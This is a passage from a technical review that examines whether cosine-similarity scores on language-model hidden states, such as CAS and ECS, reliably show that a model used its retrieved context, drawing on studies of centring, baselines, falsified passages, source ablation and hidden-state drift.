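The argument applies only partly to transformers. Each layer normalises the hidden state by its overall length, so stretching one coordinate throughout the residual stream would generally change what the model computes. But coordinates can still be rescaled after the final normalisation, which has a learned weight for each one. Halving one of these weights and doubling the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves all the logits unchanged. Suppose the normalised state is (2, 1) and the vectors for "river" and "money" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, and CAS is 0.67.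 After the change, the state is (1, 1) and the word vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are still 2 and 1, but the two cosines are now equal and CAS is 0.5. The same change would alter ECS computed from normalised states.

This example shows that two models with identical outputs on every prompt can have different CAS values. It doesn't make the scores of real models arbitrary, because training usually penalises large weights, which favours some scalings over others. Many small models also use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, which removes the freedom to rescale.

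### Comparing a middle layer with the output vocabulary

A model applies its unembedding only to the last hidden state, so computing CAS at an earlier layer assumes that layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. This is somewhat plausible because every layer adds to the same running total, and information stays in the same direction unless a later layer changes it. But a later layer can read information from one direction and write the result in another.

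Suppose the final layer represents "river" as (1, 0) and "money" as (0, 1), but a middle layer reverses them. A middle-layer state of (0, 1) then represents "river", but its cosine is 0 with the unembedding vector for "river" and 1 with the one for "money". If "river" is the right meaning, CAS would be 0 even though the state represents it perfectly. A later rise in the score would look like the model correcting an error, although only the coordinates had changed.

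The tuned lens is a correction for this mismatch. For each layer, a researcher trains a matrix A and an offset b, so that the translated state

h' = A h + b

gives, after normalisation and unembedding, a word distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. In the example, A would swap the two coordinates. The offset can also cancel a constant direction that all states at that layer share. A version of CAS with a tuned lens would simply use h' in place of h.

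The drawback is that A is trained to match the model's own final prediction. If the word "deposit" in a prompt usually leads to an answer about money, A can learn to translate traces of "deposit" into "money" at a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer. The translated score could then predict the output well without accurately describing the hidden state. The correction also has no effect at the last layer, where Bhatia and colleagues found their strong correlation with errors, because no translation is needed there.

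ECS avoids this mismatch because both of its vectors come from the final layer. ContextualLens often compares vectors from different layers, so it relies on the same assumption as CAS, that the two layers use the same coordinates. Choosing the layers that work best on other questions is a reasonable safeguard, but it doesn't show that this assumption holds.

### Centring, standardising and whitening

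Defenders of cosine similarity can reply that most of these are ordinary measurement problems with ordinary remedies. Centring subtracts the average state μ, computed over many texts. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, so that no coordinate dominates merely because it varies more. Whitening uses the full covariance matrix Σ to remove the correlations between coordinates as well:

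- centred: x − μ
- standardised: (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i for each coordinate i
- whitened: Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring and standardising against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the ratings in almost every layer of all four models. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The dominant coordinates there vary a lot from token to token, and centring removes only their average. After standardising, the late layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. This supports the defenders, because the late layers did contain information about word meaning, even though the raw cosines did not reflect it.

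Whitening is riskier. In Qwen3-8B, it would give each of the thousands of directions that share the remaining 2% of the variance as much weight as each of the two dominant directions. If those smaller directions contain mostly noise, whitening would amplify it. However, Holmström and colleagues found that they held most of the information that distinguished one language from another. Whitening also needs more sample states than each state has coordinates, which means several thousand for most current models.

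*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) offers perhaps the best defence of reading a cosine as shared meaning. Independent component analysis usually starts with whitening, then rotates the vectors to make the axes as independent as possible. Afterwards, most of an embedding's values are near zero and the axes are easier to interpret. The cosine is then a sum of products, one for each axis, each measuring how much of that axis's meaning the two embeddings share. A researcher can see which axes produce a high cosine, and the paper gives a test of whether each axis's contribution is statistically significant.

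*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on centring. The researchers asked eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to pick which two of 16 nouns were most closely related to a given noun, and repeated this until each of 5,000 nouns had appeared with every other. They counted two nouns as similar if the model made similar choices for them. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.43 with the centred cosine of the nouns' hidden states, compared with 0.20 with similarities from FastText, an older set of word vectors.

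They also predicted the hidden-state cosines of unseen nouns from several similarity measures, including the model's choices and the hidden states of the other models. The predictions explained 50.3% of the variance in raw cosines and 58.7% in centred ones. Raw cosines are evidently far from meaningless, and centring makes a moderate difference. Without the model's choices, the figures were 49.3% and 56.9%, so most of the improvement from centring didn't depend on them. The experiment compares single nouns, which is much easier than comparing an answer with a passage.

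### Baselines from unrelated text

Researchers can also leave the vectors unchanged and compare a cosine with μ₀, the average cosine for unrelated text at the same layer. The table shows three ways to make this comparison in the first example, where μ₀ is 0.9 and r is the cosine between the individual parts.

| r | Raw cosine | cos − μ₀ | cos / μ₀ | (cos − μ₀) / (1 − μ₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
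| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1 |

Only the last column recovers r, and the match is exact because every state in the example has the same length. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for each model and layer, after finding average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

*Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models on questions in various languages about English passages. It divided the average cosine between the English and non-English versions of the same question by the average cosine between different questions in that non-English language. This baseline is demanding because different questions in one language share their vocabulary and prompt format. A ratio above 1 means that the content of the question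 outweighs the language. For the last token before the answer, the ratio levelled off at a high value from about the middle of the network. But cosine cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible ratio is 1.11 when the baseline is 0.9 and 5 when it is 0.2. The ratio can therefore change between layers simply because the baseline does.

An average also doesn't show how much the cosines of unrelated pairs vary. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measures this variation in a study of whether successive layers of Llama cancel each other's contributions. Cosines between contributions to different tokens had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so a cutoff of −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean. Researchers could set a cutoff for a grounding score in the same way, using answers paired with the wrong passages.

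The unrelated text has to resemble the real text in other respects, such as length and word frequency. Diera and colleagues found that the similarity between programs and English problem descriptions closely followed the average length of programs in each programming language, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. This was after centring the vectors, which evidently doesn't remove the effect of length, so they used only programs of 200 to 800 characters. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) showed that cosines in BERT understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments. An answer made of common words could therefore score lower than one full of rare names, even if the passage supports both equally well.

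### Correcting CAS and ECS

The published formulas for CAS and ECS include none of these corrections. CAS divides by the length of each word's vector, but this does not remove a direction the vectors share. CAS also uses the logit lens without a trained translation.

Centring both the hidden states and the unembedding vectors would remove the shared direction from CAS. It would also make many of the cosines negative, which CAS would count as similarity because it uses absolute values. A better solution is to subtract the average cosine of the competing words from that of the fitting words. In the river example, the difference is 0.10 − 0.025 = 0.075, and it stays the same if all the cosines rise by 0.2 or 0.8. This measure would still overlap with the logits at the final layer, and someone would still have to sort the words into fitting and competing ones.

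For ECS, standardising is better than centring alone, because the score uses the final layer, where centring failed in GPT-2 and XLNet. Subtracting one constant baseline for the whole model would make the scores easier to read but wouldn't change the AUROC. A baseline can change the ranking only if it differs between answers, such as the cosine between each answer and an unrelated passage of similar length. This requires a second run of the model to get hidden states for the unrelated passage, which isn't in the original prompt.

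The cosine also depends on which average is subtracted from the hidden states. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* points out that hidden states from one prompt resemble each other partly because they all draw on the same text. Subtracting an average over thousands of prompts removes what all texts have in common but keeps the topic of the passage. Subtracting an average over the passage itself removes much of the topic too, so the cosine depends more on how one sentence about the Harwick ferry differs from another.

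## Whether similarity separates real support from related or false text

A passage that gives the wrong ferry time can share every word but one with a passage that gives the right time. Correcting the geometry of the vectors doesn't help tell the two passages apart, because they really are alike. A measure of support has to respond to that one word, and a useful test changes only that word.

### Correct, falsified and irrelevant passages

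Liu and colleagues ran such a test on TriviaQA, using three passages for each question. The correct passage was an evidence document from the dataset, which GPT-4o summarised if it was longer than 500 tokens. For the falsified passage, GPT-4o replaced every reference to the right answer with a plausible wrong one and kept the rest of the text. The irrelevant passage was the correct passage for a different question.

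Their score combines the two halves of ReDeEP:

Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS

They averaged ECS over heads, layers and answer tokens, and PKS over layers and answer tokens. They chose λ so that the rescaled PKS had the same mean as ECS. They interpret a high Ψ as strong reliance on the passage. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the correct passage scored higher than the alternative. "Log-likelihood" is the same comparison using the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens.

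| Model | Above falsified: Ψ | Above falsified: log-likelihood | Above irrelevant: Ψ | Above irrelevant: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 85.5 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 70.2 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2 | 82.6 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 75.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 | 80.6 |
| Average | 79.2 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 76.6 |

Guessing would give 50%. Ψ does well here, especially since log-likelihood requires the right answer and Ψ doesn't.

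Liu and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The rating was higher with the correct passage than with the falsified one on only about 20% of questions. Ties count as failures, so a model that answers "95" both times lowers this figure without preferring the false text. The ratings separated correct passages from irrelevant ones much better. When LLaMA 3 8B rated its confidence before answering, its rating was higher with the correct passage on 93.6% of questions, a better result than Ψ achieved.

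The irrelevant passages were also easy to recognise, because they were selected partly for low similarity to the correct passage. Liu and colleagues accepted one only if it shared no words with the right answer and its text embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with that of the correct passage. A related passage, such as a leaflet about a different ferry, would be a harder test, since the hidden states for relevant and distracting documents can overlap.

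Liu and colleagues left two of the six models out of the table, LLaMA 2 13B because it required too much computation and Gemma 2 9B because they could not apply ECS to it. Every second layer in Gemma 2 uses sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. According to their appendix, this prevented them from tracking the most attended tokens correctly. The passages were short enough to fit within a window of a few thousand tokens, so the obstacle may have been the software and not the measure. Gemma's omission is unfortunate because irrelevant passages hardly affected its accuracy, which fell only from 0.749 without a passage to 0.727. LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy fell from 0.708 to 0.579.

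### Why the score falls when the passage is false

Falsified passages had a much larger effect, cutting LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy to 0.358, compared with 0.888 for correct passages. The two versions of each passage differ only in the answer they give, so changing that answer must have made a right response wrong on at least 53% of the questions. The model was using the passage in these cases, if use is defined as a change in the output.

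Ψ nevertheless fell on 85.5% of questions. If both figures describe the same questions, Ψ fell in at least 73% of the cases where the false passage changed a right response into a wrong one. A score that measured only reliance on the passage would not be expected to fall in those cases.

One explanation is that Ψ tracks agreement between the passage and what the model learned in training. When the two agree, the feed-forward layers make little change, so PKS stays low. When they conflict, the feed-forward layers may push towards the answer learned in training and raise PKS, even if the model ends up giving the passage's answer.

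Qwen 2.5 7B answered 55.8% of the questions correctly without a passage, and Ψ fell on 85.2%. Even if Ψ fell on every question the model could answer from memory, it must also have fallen on about two-thirds of the others. So agreement with answers the model can produce unaided doesn't fully explain the falls in Ψ for this model. For LLaMA 3 8B, the same calculation gives 50%, which is what guessing would produce. This check isn't decisive, because a model may recognise an answer that it can't produce unaided.

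The other explanation is that the false text only partly influenced the models. LLaMA 3 8B still answered 36% of questions correctly, and it may have been less certain than usual when it answered wrongly. The falsified passages also contained clues to the right answer. In one example, the answer is the musical *My Fair Lady*, and the passage credits the music to Frederick Loewe and the lyrics to Alan Jay Lerner. If GPT-4o changed only the title, the passage would still name Loewe and Lerner, but as the writers of a different musical.

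*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which incoherent swaps of this kind made a text look implausible, whereas models followed fluent false text 96% of the time. LLaMA 3 8B followed at most 64% of its falsified passages, which is consistent with partial resistance, although the experiments used different models and questions. In the single-source tests in *Three Regimes*, four of five models followed the passage about equally often when their certainty in their own answer was low (97% to 100%) and when it was high (94% to 99%).

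Rewriting each passage so that everything in it fits the false answer could separate the two explanations. If the model then followed the text almost every time and Ψ still fell, resistance would be an unlikely cause.

Neither explanation says much about cosine similarity on its own, because Liu and colleagues don't report ECS without PKS. The rescaling makes this a serious gap. Equal means don't imply equal influence, as these invented numbers show:

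| Passage | ECS | PKS | Ψ with λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.59 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Falsified | 0.61 | 0.022 | −0.05 |

ECS is higher for the falsified passage, but Ψ is higher for the correct one because λ turns a tiny difference in PKS into a large one. This could easily happen if a shared direction keeps ECS within a narrow range. PKS also contains information about correctness that doesn't depend on a passage. When the models answered TriviaQA questions without context, a classifier trained on PKS alone predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77.

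Liu and colleagues discuss ECS separately for a few selected examples, in which it varied between answer tokens but changed little between layers. They infer that attention to the context is spread throughout the network. A simpler explanation is that the ECS formula compares final-layer states whichever layer supplies the attention weights.

### Relevance is easier to detect than correctness

Comparing two passages for the same question controls for differences between questions. A monitoring system usually has one passage and one answer, so it needs a threshold that works for every question. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) show that finding such a threshold can be much harder than comparing passages for one question, though they tested statistics related to cosine similarity, not the cosine between an answer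 and its context.

Their "hidden score" measures how much the hidden states of a text spread out in different directions. If the m states at one layer form the rows of a matrix H, it is

hidden score = (1/m) log det(H Hᵀ)

The matrix H Hᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of states. For two states of length 1 with a cosine of c, the determinant of this matrix is 1 − c², so the hidden score is 0 when the states are at right angles and −0.51 when their cosine is 0.8. A second statistic, matrix entropy, measures how evenly the eigenvalues of the same matrix are distributed. It is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The attention score is the average logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself.

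Yeats and colleagues built questions with numerical answers in three domains: multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a sequence. Every response followed a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They made wrong responses by changing the number and irrelevant responses by pairing a response with a different question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then processed these texts. The table gives the AUROC for the largest errors and the most irrelevant responses.

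| Domain | Wrong: hidden score | Wrong: matrix entropy | Wrong: attention score | Irrelevant: hidden score | Irrelevant: matrix entropy | Irrelevant: attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

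The statistics detect wrong multiplication answers easily, but every statistic performs close to chance when the domains are pooled. Typical scores differ more between domains than between right and wrong answers within one. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, since each comes from the best-performing of 32 layers, chosen on the same data. The statistics detected errors worst in counting, which is the closest of the three domains to grounding because its answer depends on a sequence in the prompt and not on stored facts.

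Irrelevant responses remain easy to detect after pooling, but repetition may explain much of this, because a correct response repeats the user's question word for word and an irrelevant one repeats a different question. The hidden score worked best in the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text's meaning. Results for contradictory responses also suggest that repetition matters. Yeats and colleagues made these responses by repeating the template sentence with different answers, and both scores ranked nearly all of them as better than correct ones (pooled AUROC was 0.03 for the hidden score and 0.08 for the attention score). Matrix entropy detected them perfectly, so related statistics can fail in opposite ways.

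Comparing each response with altered copies of itself solved most of the pooling problem. Yeats and colleagues added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response, computed the statistic f for each copy, and used their mean μ and standard deviation σ to normalise the original:

f* = (f − μ) / σ

Suppose a correct multiplication response scores 3.0 and its altered copies average 3.4, while a correct history response scores 5.0 and its altered copies average 5.4. No single threshold on the raw scores can flag the altered multiplication responses without also flagging the correct history response. But if σ is 0.2 for each, subtracting the copies' average and dividing by σ gives both correct responses a normalised score of −2. On the smallest errors, normalising raised the pooled AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score.

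The hidden states therefore contained a strong signal of correctness that the raw statistics obscured. In multiplication and history, this signal must come from the model's own knowledge or calculation, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The method also requires a person to locate the answer and choose suitable alternatives, which is much easier for numbers than for explanations.

A researcher could apply the same idea to ECS by keeping the ferry passage fixed and comparing the ECS of "It leaves at six" with that of the same sentence with "five" or "seven" instead. This would cancel most of the effects of topic, wording and length. The comparison might still fail on a leaflet that gives both six and nine as departure times, since the wrong time would also appear in the text.

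### Which errors text embeddings miss

Angles between whole texts have a similar weakness. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) divides hallucinations into three types. Unfaithfulness means the response ignores the supplied context. Confabulation means it invents something foreign to the subject, such as the claim that FDIC, the US deposit insurer, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A factual error has the right subject but a wrong detail, such as the claim that the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000.

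Marín uses the Semantic Grounding Index (SGI), which compares the response's angles to the question and the passage, to detect unfaithfulness. For confabulation, he introduces the Directional Grounding Index (DGI), which needs no passage. It first finds the direction from the question q to the response r, after scaling both vectors to length 1:

d = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

DGI = d · μ

μ is the average direction for a reference set of good answers, also scaled to length 1. DGI is therefore the cosine between μ and the direction from the question to this response. If q is (1, 0) and good answers are near (0, 1), a response at (0, 1) has a DGI of 1. A response at (0, −1) is just as far from the question, but its DGI is 0.

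In the January 2026 version of the paper, when μ came from the same dataset as the test examples, DGI had an AUROC of 0.99 on HaluEval questions and answers, 0.68 on HaluEval dialogues and 0.76 on TruthfulQA. When μ came from another dataset, the average AUROC was 0.50. The directions for the three datasets were almost at right angles to each other, so a direction that works on one is of little use on another.

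Marín argues that these benchmarks contain text from models told to fabricate, and that DGI detects the resulting writing style. This is plausible for HaluEval, but people wrote the false answers in TruthfulQA. He also wrote 142 confabulations by hand about finance, medicine and law. A single direction separated these from good answers with an AUROC of 0.96, and performance fell by only 3.8% across domains. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the good answers, so DGI may partly have separated machine writing from human writing, a problem similar to the one he identifies in the benchmarks.

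His conclusion that embedding geometry can't detect factual errors still rests mainly on SGI's failure on TruthfulQA. DGI's AUROC of 0.76 on the same dataset is in tension with that conclusion. Either some factual errors can be detected in the embedding, or the true and false answers differ in style. The poor transfer to other datasets makes style the more likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish which is correct.

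Marín also suggests that supplying a passage with the right figure turns a factual error into unfaithfulness, which SGI can then detect. The geometry makes this doubtful. By the triangle inequality, if two responses are 2° apart, their angles to any question or passage can differ by at most 2°. Suppose the right response is 60° from the question and 40° from the passage, giving an SGI of 1.5. The wrong response must have an SGI between 58/42 = 1.38 and 62/38 = 1.63. Even the lower value is above the average of about 1.2 for valid responses, so a threshold that passes most valid responses will also pass the wrong one.

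*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) measures how many faithful answers a detector wrongly flags when conformal prediction is used to set its threshold so that it catches a guaranteed share of hallucinations. Embedding methods wrongly flagged no faithful answers on a synthetic dataset, but 50% on WikiBio, 88% on RAGTruth and 100% on HaluEval. The paper attributes the lower rate on WikiBio to GPT-3's cruder errors, which fits Marín's distinction between inventing foreign material and getting a detail wrong.

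A 100% false-alarm rate on HaluEval is compatible with the AUROC of about 0.8 that Marín found there for SGI, because a single detector can produce both. Suppose a detector scores 19 of 20 hallucinations as less grounded than every faithful answer, but scores the last as more grounded than all of them. Its AUROC is 0.95, but catching all 20 hallucinations means flagging every faithful answer too. A few very convincing errors can therefore make a detector useless when missing one would do serious harm.

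### When similarity helps define the labels

An evaluation can hide these errors if it also uses similarity to label answers as grounded. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, 20 are off topic and 10 are near misses, such as "seven" instead of "six". A similarity detector that gives the right answers and the near misses the same high score has an AUROC of 0.83. If the near misses are also labelled as grounded because they resemble the right answer, the same detector's AUROC rises to 1.

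Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) provide an example of such labels in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, which includes questions that the passage can't answer, and labelled the responses in two ways. Under their hybrid label, a response counts as grounded if it contains a reference answer or if its text embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 with that of a reference answer. For unanswerable questions, only a response that declines to answer counts as grounded.

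Either of the first two steps can accept a response that should be rejected. If the reference answer is "six", the hybrid label would accept the wrong response "It leaves at nine, not six" because it contains "six". The cosine step can accept a response that is close to the reference but adds something that isn't in the passage.

The second label came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which judged whether the passage fully supported the response. Salehmohamed and colleagues found that the two labels tended to disagree on responses close to a reference answer but not fully supported, including plausible paraphrases that went beyond the passage. Accuracy on these responses matters most for a measure of grounding.

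They stored both labels but used Mistral's to train their main detectors, which avoids most of the circularity. On 5,000 new examples, the best detector, a small transformer that takes hidden states from all layers as input, had an AUROC of 0.86. Cosine similarity between the response and the reference answers had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. This may be because unanswerable questions have no reference answer, so a correct refusal has nothing to be compared with. The result is also weak evidence about ECS, which measures similarity to the passage, not to a reference answer.

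Mistral, the language model used as the judge, may accept the same convincing mistakes that an embedding does, and the trained detector would then learn to accept them too. Salehmohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and suggest having people check the responses on which the two labels disagree. That would help, but it wouldn't catch near misses that both methods label as supported, so people should also check some responses on which the labels agree.

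## Whether similarity follows use when the context or the hidden state is changed

Some critics would not accept cosine similarity as evidence of use even if researchers solved every problem with the geometry of the vectors and the labels, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. They think only an intervention can show what the model relies on.

A hypothetical hidden state with two numbers shows why cosine similarity to the context doesn't reveal which parts of the state the later layers use. The first number encodes the topic of the passage, and the second determines whether the model answers "six" or "nine". If the passage vector is (1, 0) and the state is (3, 1), their cosine is 0.95 and the model answers "six". Setting the state's first number to 0 lowers the cosine to 0 without changing the answer. Setting the second number to −1 instead changes the answer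 to "nine" but leaves the cosine at 0.95.

Elazar and colleagues' experiment on removing properties, first released as *Amnesic Probing* (2020), works in a similar way. They took a property such as a word's part of speech out of the hidden states and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. If the property occupies a single direction w of length 1, removing it means subtracting the part of the state h that lies in that direction:

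h' = h − (h · w) w

If removing a direction from the hidden state leaves the predictions unchanged, the model was probably not relying on that direction. This test can mislead, though, because the model may keep a second copy of the property elsewhere. The direction may also hold other information, so that removing it does more damage than intended. Removing a random direction is a useful control for this damage.

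Defenders of similarity measures can reasonably reply that an indicator doesn't have to be a cause, just as a thermometer is useful without causing the fever. But someone has to check the thermometer against known temperatures. A measure of whether a model uses its context needs the same check against known cases, and those have to come from interventions.

### Removing passages

The simplest intervention is to remove a passage. In *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling*, Li, Guo and Kumar (2022) tested a model on 3,610 questions from Google searches, giving it 20 retrieved passages for each. For the 3,354 questions whose answer appeared in at least one passage, they deleted every passage containing the answer and ran the model again, excluding 37 questions that had too few passages left.

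The answer changed in 3,026 of the remaining 3,317 cases, or 91%. In 2,765 of those, the model switched to another answer that appeared in the passages that were left. This is strong evidence that the model used the passages, although it had been trained to answer from them. In the other 291 cases, or about 9%, the model gave the same answer without any passage that contained it. It may have known the answer already or inferred it from the other passages. In these cases, a matching word was a poor sign that the model needed the passage.

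Deleting all the matching passages at once doesn't show how much each one contributed. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method for dividing the credit. It keeps the response fixed, removes different combinations of sources from the context, and records how probable the response remains each time. It then fits a simple model that predicts this probability from the sources that are present. In a version that uses log-probabilities, the prediction is

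log p ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v_i is 1 if source i is in the context and 0 if it isn't. The weight w_i is the source's attribution score. The method can also score the sources of a single statement instead of the whole response.

When sources repeat each other, removing them in combination can show an effect that removing them one at a time misses. Suppose two leaflets both give the ferry time, and the probability of "six" is 0.8 with either or both of them but 0.2 with neither. Removing one leaflet at a time doesn't change the probability, so each would get a score of 0. Across all four combinations, each leaflet raises the log-probability by 1.39 when the other is missing and by 0 when it is present, so each gets the average, 0.69, as its weight.

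Ablation doesn't show which leaflet the model took its answer from when both were present. If it took the answer only from the first, removing that leaflet would make it take the same answer from the second. Ablation measures how much the answer depends on having a source available. This is close to the definition of use, but it doesn't record what happened in the original run.

*ContextCite* includes two tests of the scores given to sources in the context. The first removes the highest-scoring sources and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The second checks whether the scores predict the effects of other removals. The paper's own scoring method did better than the alternatives tested, even with only 32 ablations, though each ablation requires another run of the model.

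Both tests would work just as well for cosine similarity, and they would compare it directly with the model's use of the context, which hallucination labels can't do. In an invented example, the context contains the by-law about the day of rest and the sentence "The Harwick ferry also runs on Sundays." The ferry sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with the answer, but removing it lowers the log-probability of "six" by only 0.05. The by-law has a cosine of 0.3, and removing it lowers the log-probability by 1.10. Deleting sources in order of cosine would therefore remove the ferry sentence first, even though the answer depends more on the by-law. Liu and colleagues' falsified passages give some reason to expect such mismatches, since their combined score usually fell even though the false text often changed the answer.

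### How far a passage moves the hidden state

Adding a passage changes both the hidden state and the answer, so researchers can check whether the two changes are related. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested this on Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, which are much larger than the models in most research on ECS and CAS. They used 200 questions from each of four datasets. They classed a question as easy for a model if the model could answer it without documents, and as hard otherwise.

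They then added one document to the prompt. A relevant document contained the answer or directly supported it, a distracting one was similar to the question but did not help answer it, and a random one came from the search results for a different question. For each kind, they compared the final-layer states of the last prompt token with and without the document.

The cosine between these two states measures how far a document moves the state, not how close the state is to the document. The two are related, because if a document turns the state by 5°, the state's angle to any fixed vector, including one that represents the document, can change by at most 5°.

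Random documents moved the hidden state most, often further than relevant ones did. The table gives Gemma3-27B's responses on TriviaQA as percentages. The base version is the model before instruction tuning, the training that teaches it to follow requests.

| Version | Document | Easy: correct | Easy: declined | Hard: correct | Hard: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 7.0 |
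| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 97.6 | 0 | 98.1 |
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 52.5 | 11.9 |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 19.0 |

With a random document, the instruction-tuned Gemma declined to answer almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. The base version seldom declined, and random documents did not change its hidden state much. The large change in the instruction-tuned model's hidden state therefore seems to come from starting a refusal rather than from the document's content. Gemma is an extreme case. With random documents, Llama4-17B still answered 38.8% of its easy TriviaQA questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 33.9%.

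Relevant documents moved the state much less, but with them instruction-tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the hard questions, all of which it had failed without documents. That figure comes from only 50 questions, and failing once doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, since the base version got 15.6% of the hard questions right with a random document. Still, the relevant documents clearly helped, because the instruction-tuned model almost never answered these questions correctly with distracting or random ones.

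Yeh and Li conclude from the small movement that relevant documents often have too little influence when the model doesn't know the answer. They point out that the base version still answered 35.6% of the hard questions wrongly when given a relevant document, and they suggest that later layers give more weight to parametric knowledge. This is plausible for the questions the model still gets wrong, but hard to reconcile with the larger number it gets right.

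A small change in the hidden state's direction may also be enough to decide the answer. Suppose "six" and "nine" are the only possible answers, and the logit of "six" minus the logit of "nine" is twice the state's second number. A state of (20, −1) gives "six" a probability of 0.12. If the passage changes the state to (20, 1), the probability rises to 0.88, although the cosine between the two states is 0.995.

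Yeh and Li's additional tests partly support this reading. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish states with a relevant document from states without one, and it was highly accurate, although the states were closer to the boundary than when the document was random. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the average distance was 0.31 for relevant documents and 0.78 for random ones, after scaling all states to length 1. The movement was therefore small but consistent. However, the classifier may have detected only that the prompt contained a document, not what the document said.

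The choice of token also matters. At the last prompt token, the model predicts the first word of its answer. If the answer begins with "The last ferry" with or without the passage, the hidden states in the two cases can be very similar even though one answer ends with "six" and the other with "nine". Yeh and Li acknowledge that a single token doesn't capture what happens while the model writes the response.

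This could also explain their results on layers. In Llama4-17B, the states with relevant documents stayed far from the states without documents until about layer 35, but were near them by layer 46. Yeh and Li interpret this as parametric knowledge taking over. But the last layers may instead be discarding what the model doesn't need to predict the next word.

Adding three distracting documents to a relevant one changed the hidden state little compared with the relevant document alone, but accuracy on hard questions fell. It dropped from 62.8% to 48.4% for Llama4-17B on TriviaQA, and from 62.1% to 47.8% for Gemma on Natural Questions. The samples were small (42 and 83 hard questions), but the drops fit the idea that minor differences in direction can matter.

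### Adding context in steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, added context more gradually. They tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, first without any context and then over 15 rounds, with one more snippet in each. In one series, the snippets were on topic and mostly accurate but included a few subtle errors. In the other, they were irrelevant or misleading. The drift after t rounds is

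drift = 1 − cos(h_t, h_0)

where h_0 is the final hidden state without context and h_t is the one after t snippets.

Wei and colleagues report that drift and hallucination both increase and then level off after five to seven rounds, but their cosine results don't all follow this pattern. With relevant snippets, cosine drift in Llama3-8B rose from 0.193 in the first round to 0.239 in the third, then fell to 0.212 by the last. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell over the 15 rounds from 0.155 to 0.115 with relevant snippets and from 0.139 to 0.067 with irrelevant ones.

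The effect of relevance also depended on the model. From the third round on, relevant snippets moved Llama3-8B's hidden state further than irrelevant ones, the opposite of what Yeh and Li found. In Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant snippets moved the hidden state further. The relevant snippets contained errors and did not give the full answer, so they aren't equivalent to Yeh and Li's relevant documents. Even so, the two sets of results make it difficult to set a level of drift that would indicate that a model used the context.

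The hallucination rates are harder to trust. When the snippets were relevant, BERTScore, which measures the similarity between a response and a reference answer, was 0.8228 for all six models in every reported round from the seventh on. Six models' own answers can't all have scored the same to four decimal places, so the scored text may have included the snippets, which were the same for every model. Some complete rows of results are also identical for Llama3-8B and one of the Qwen models.

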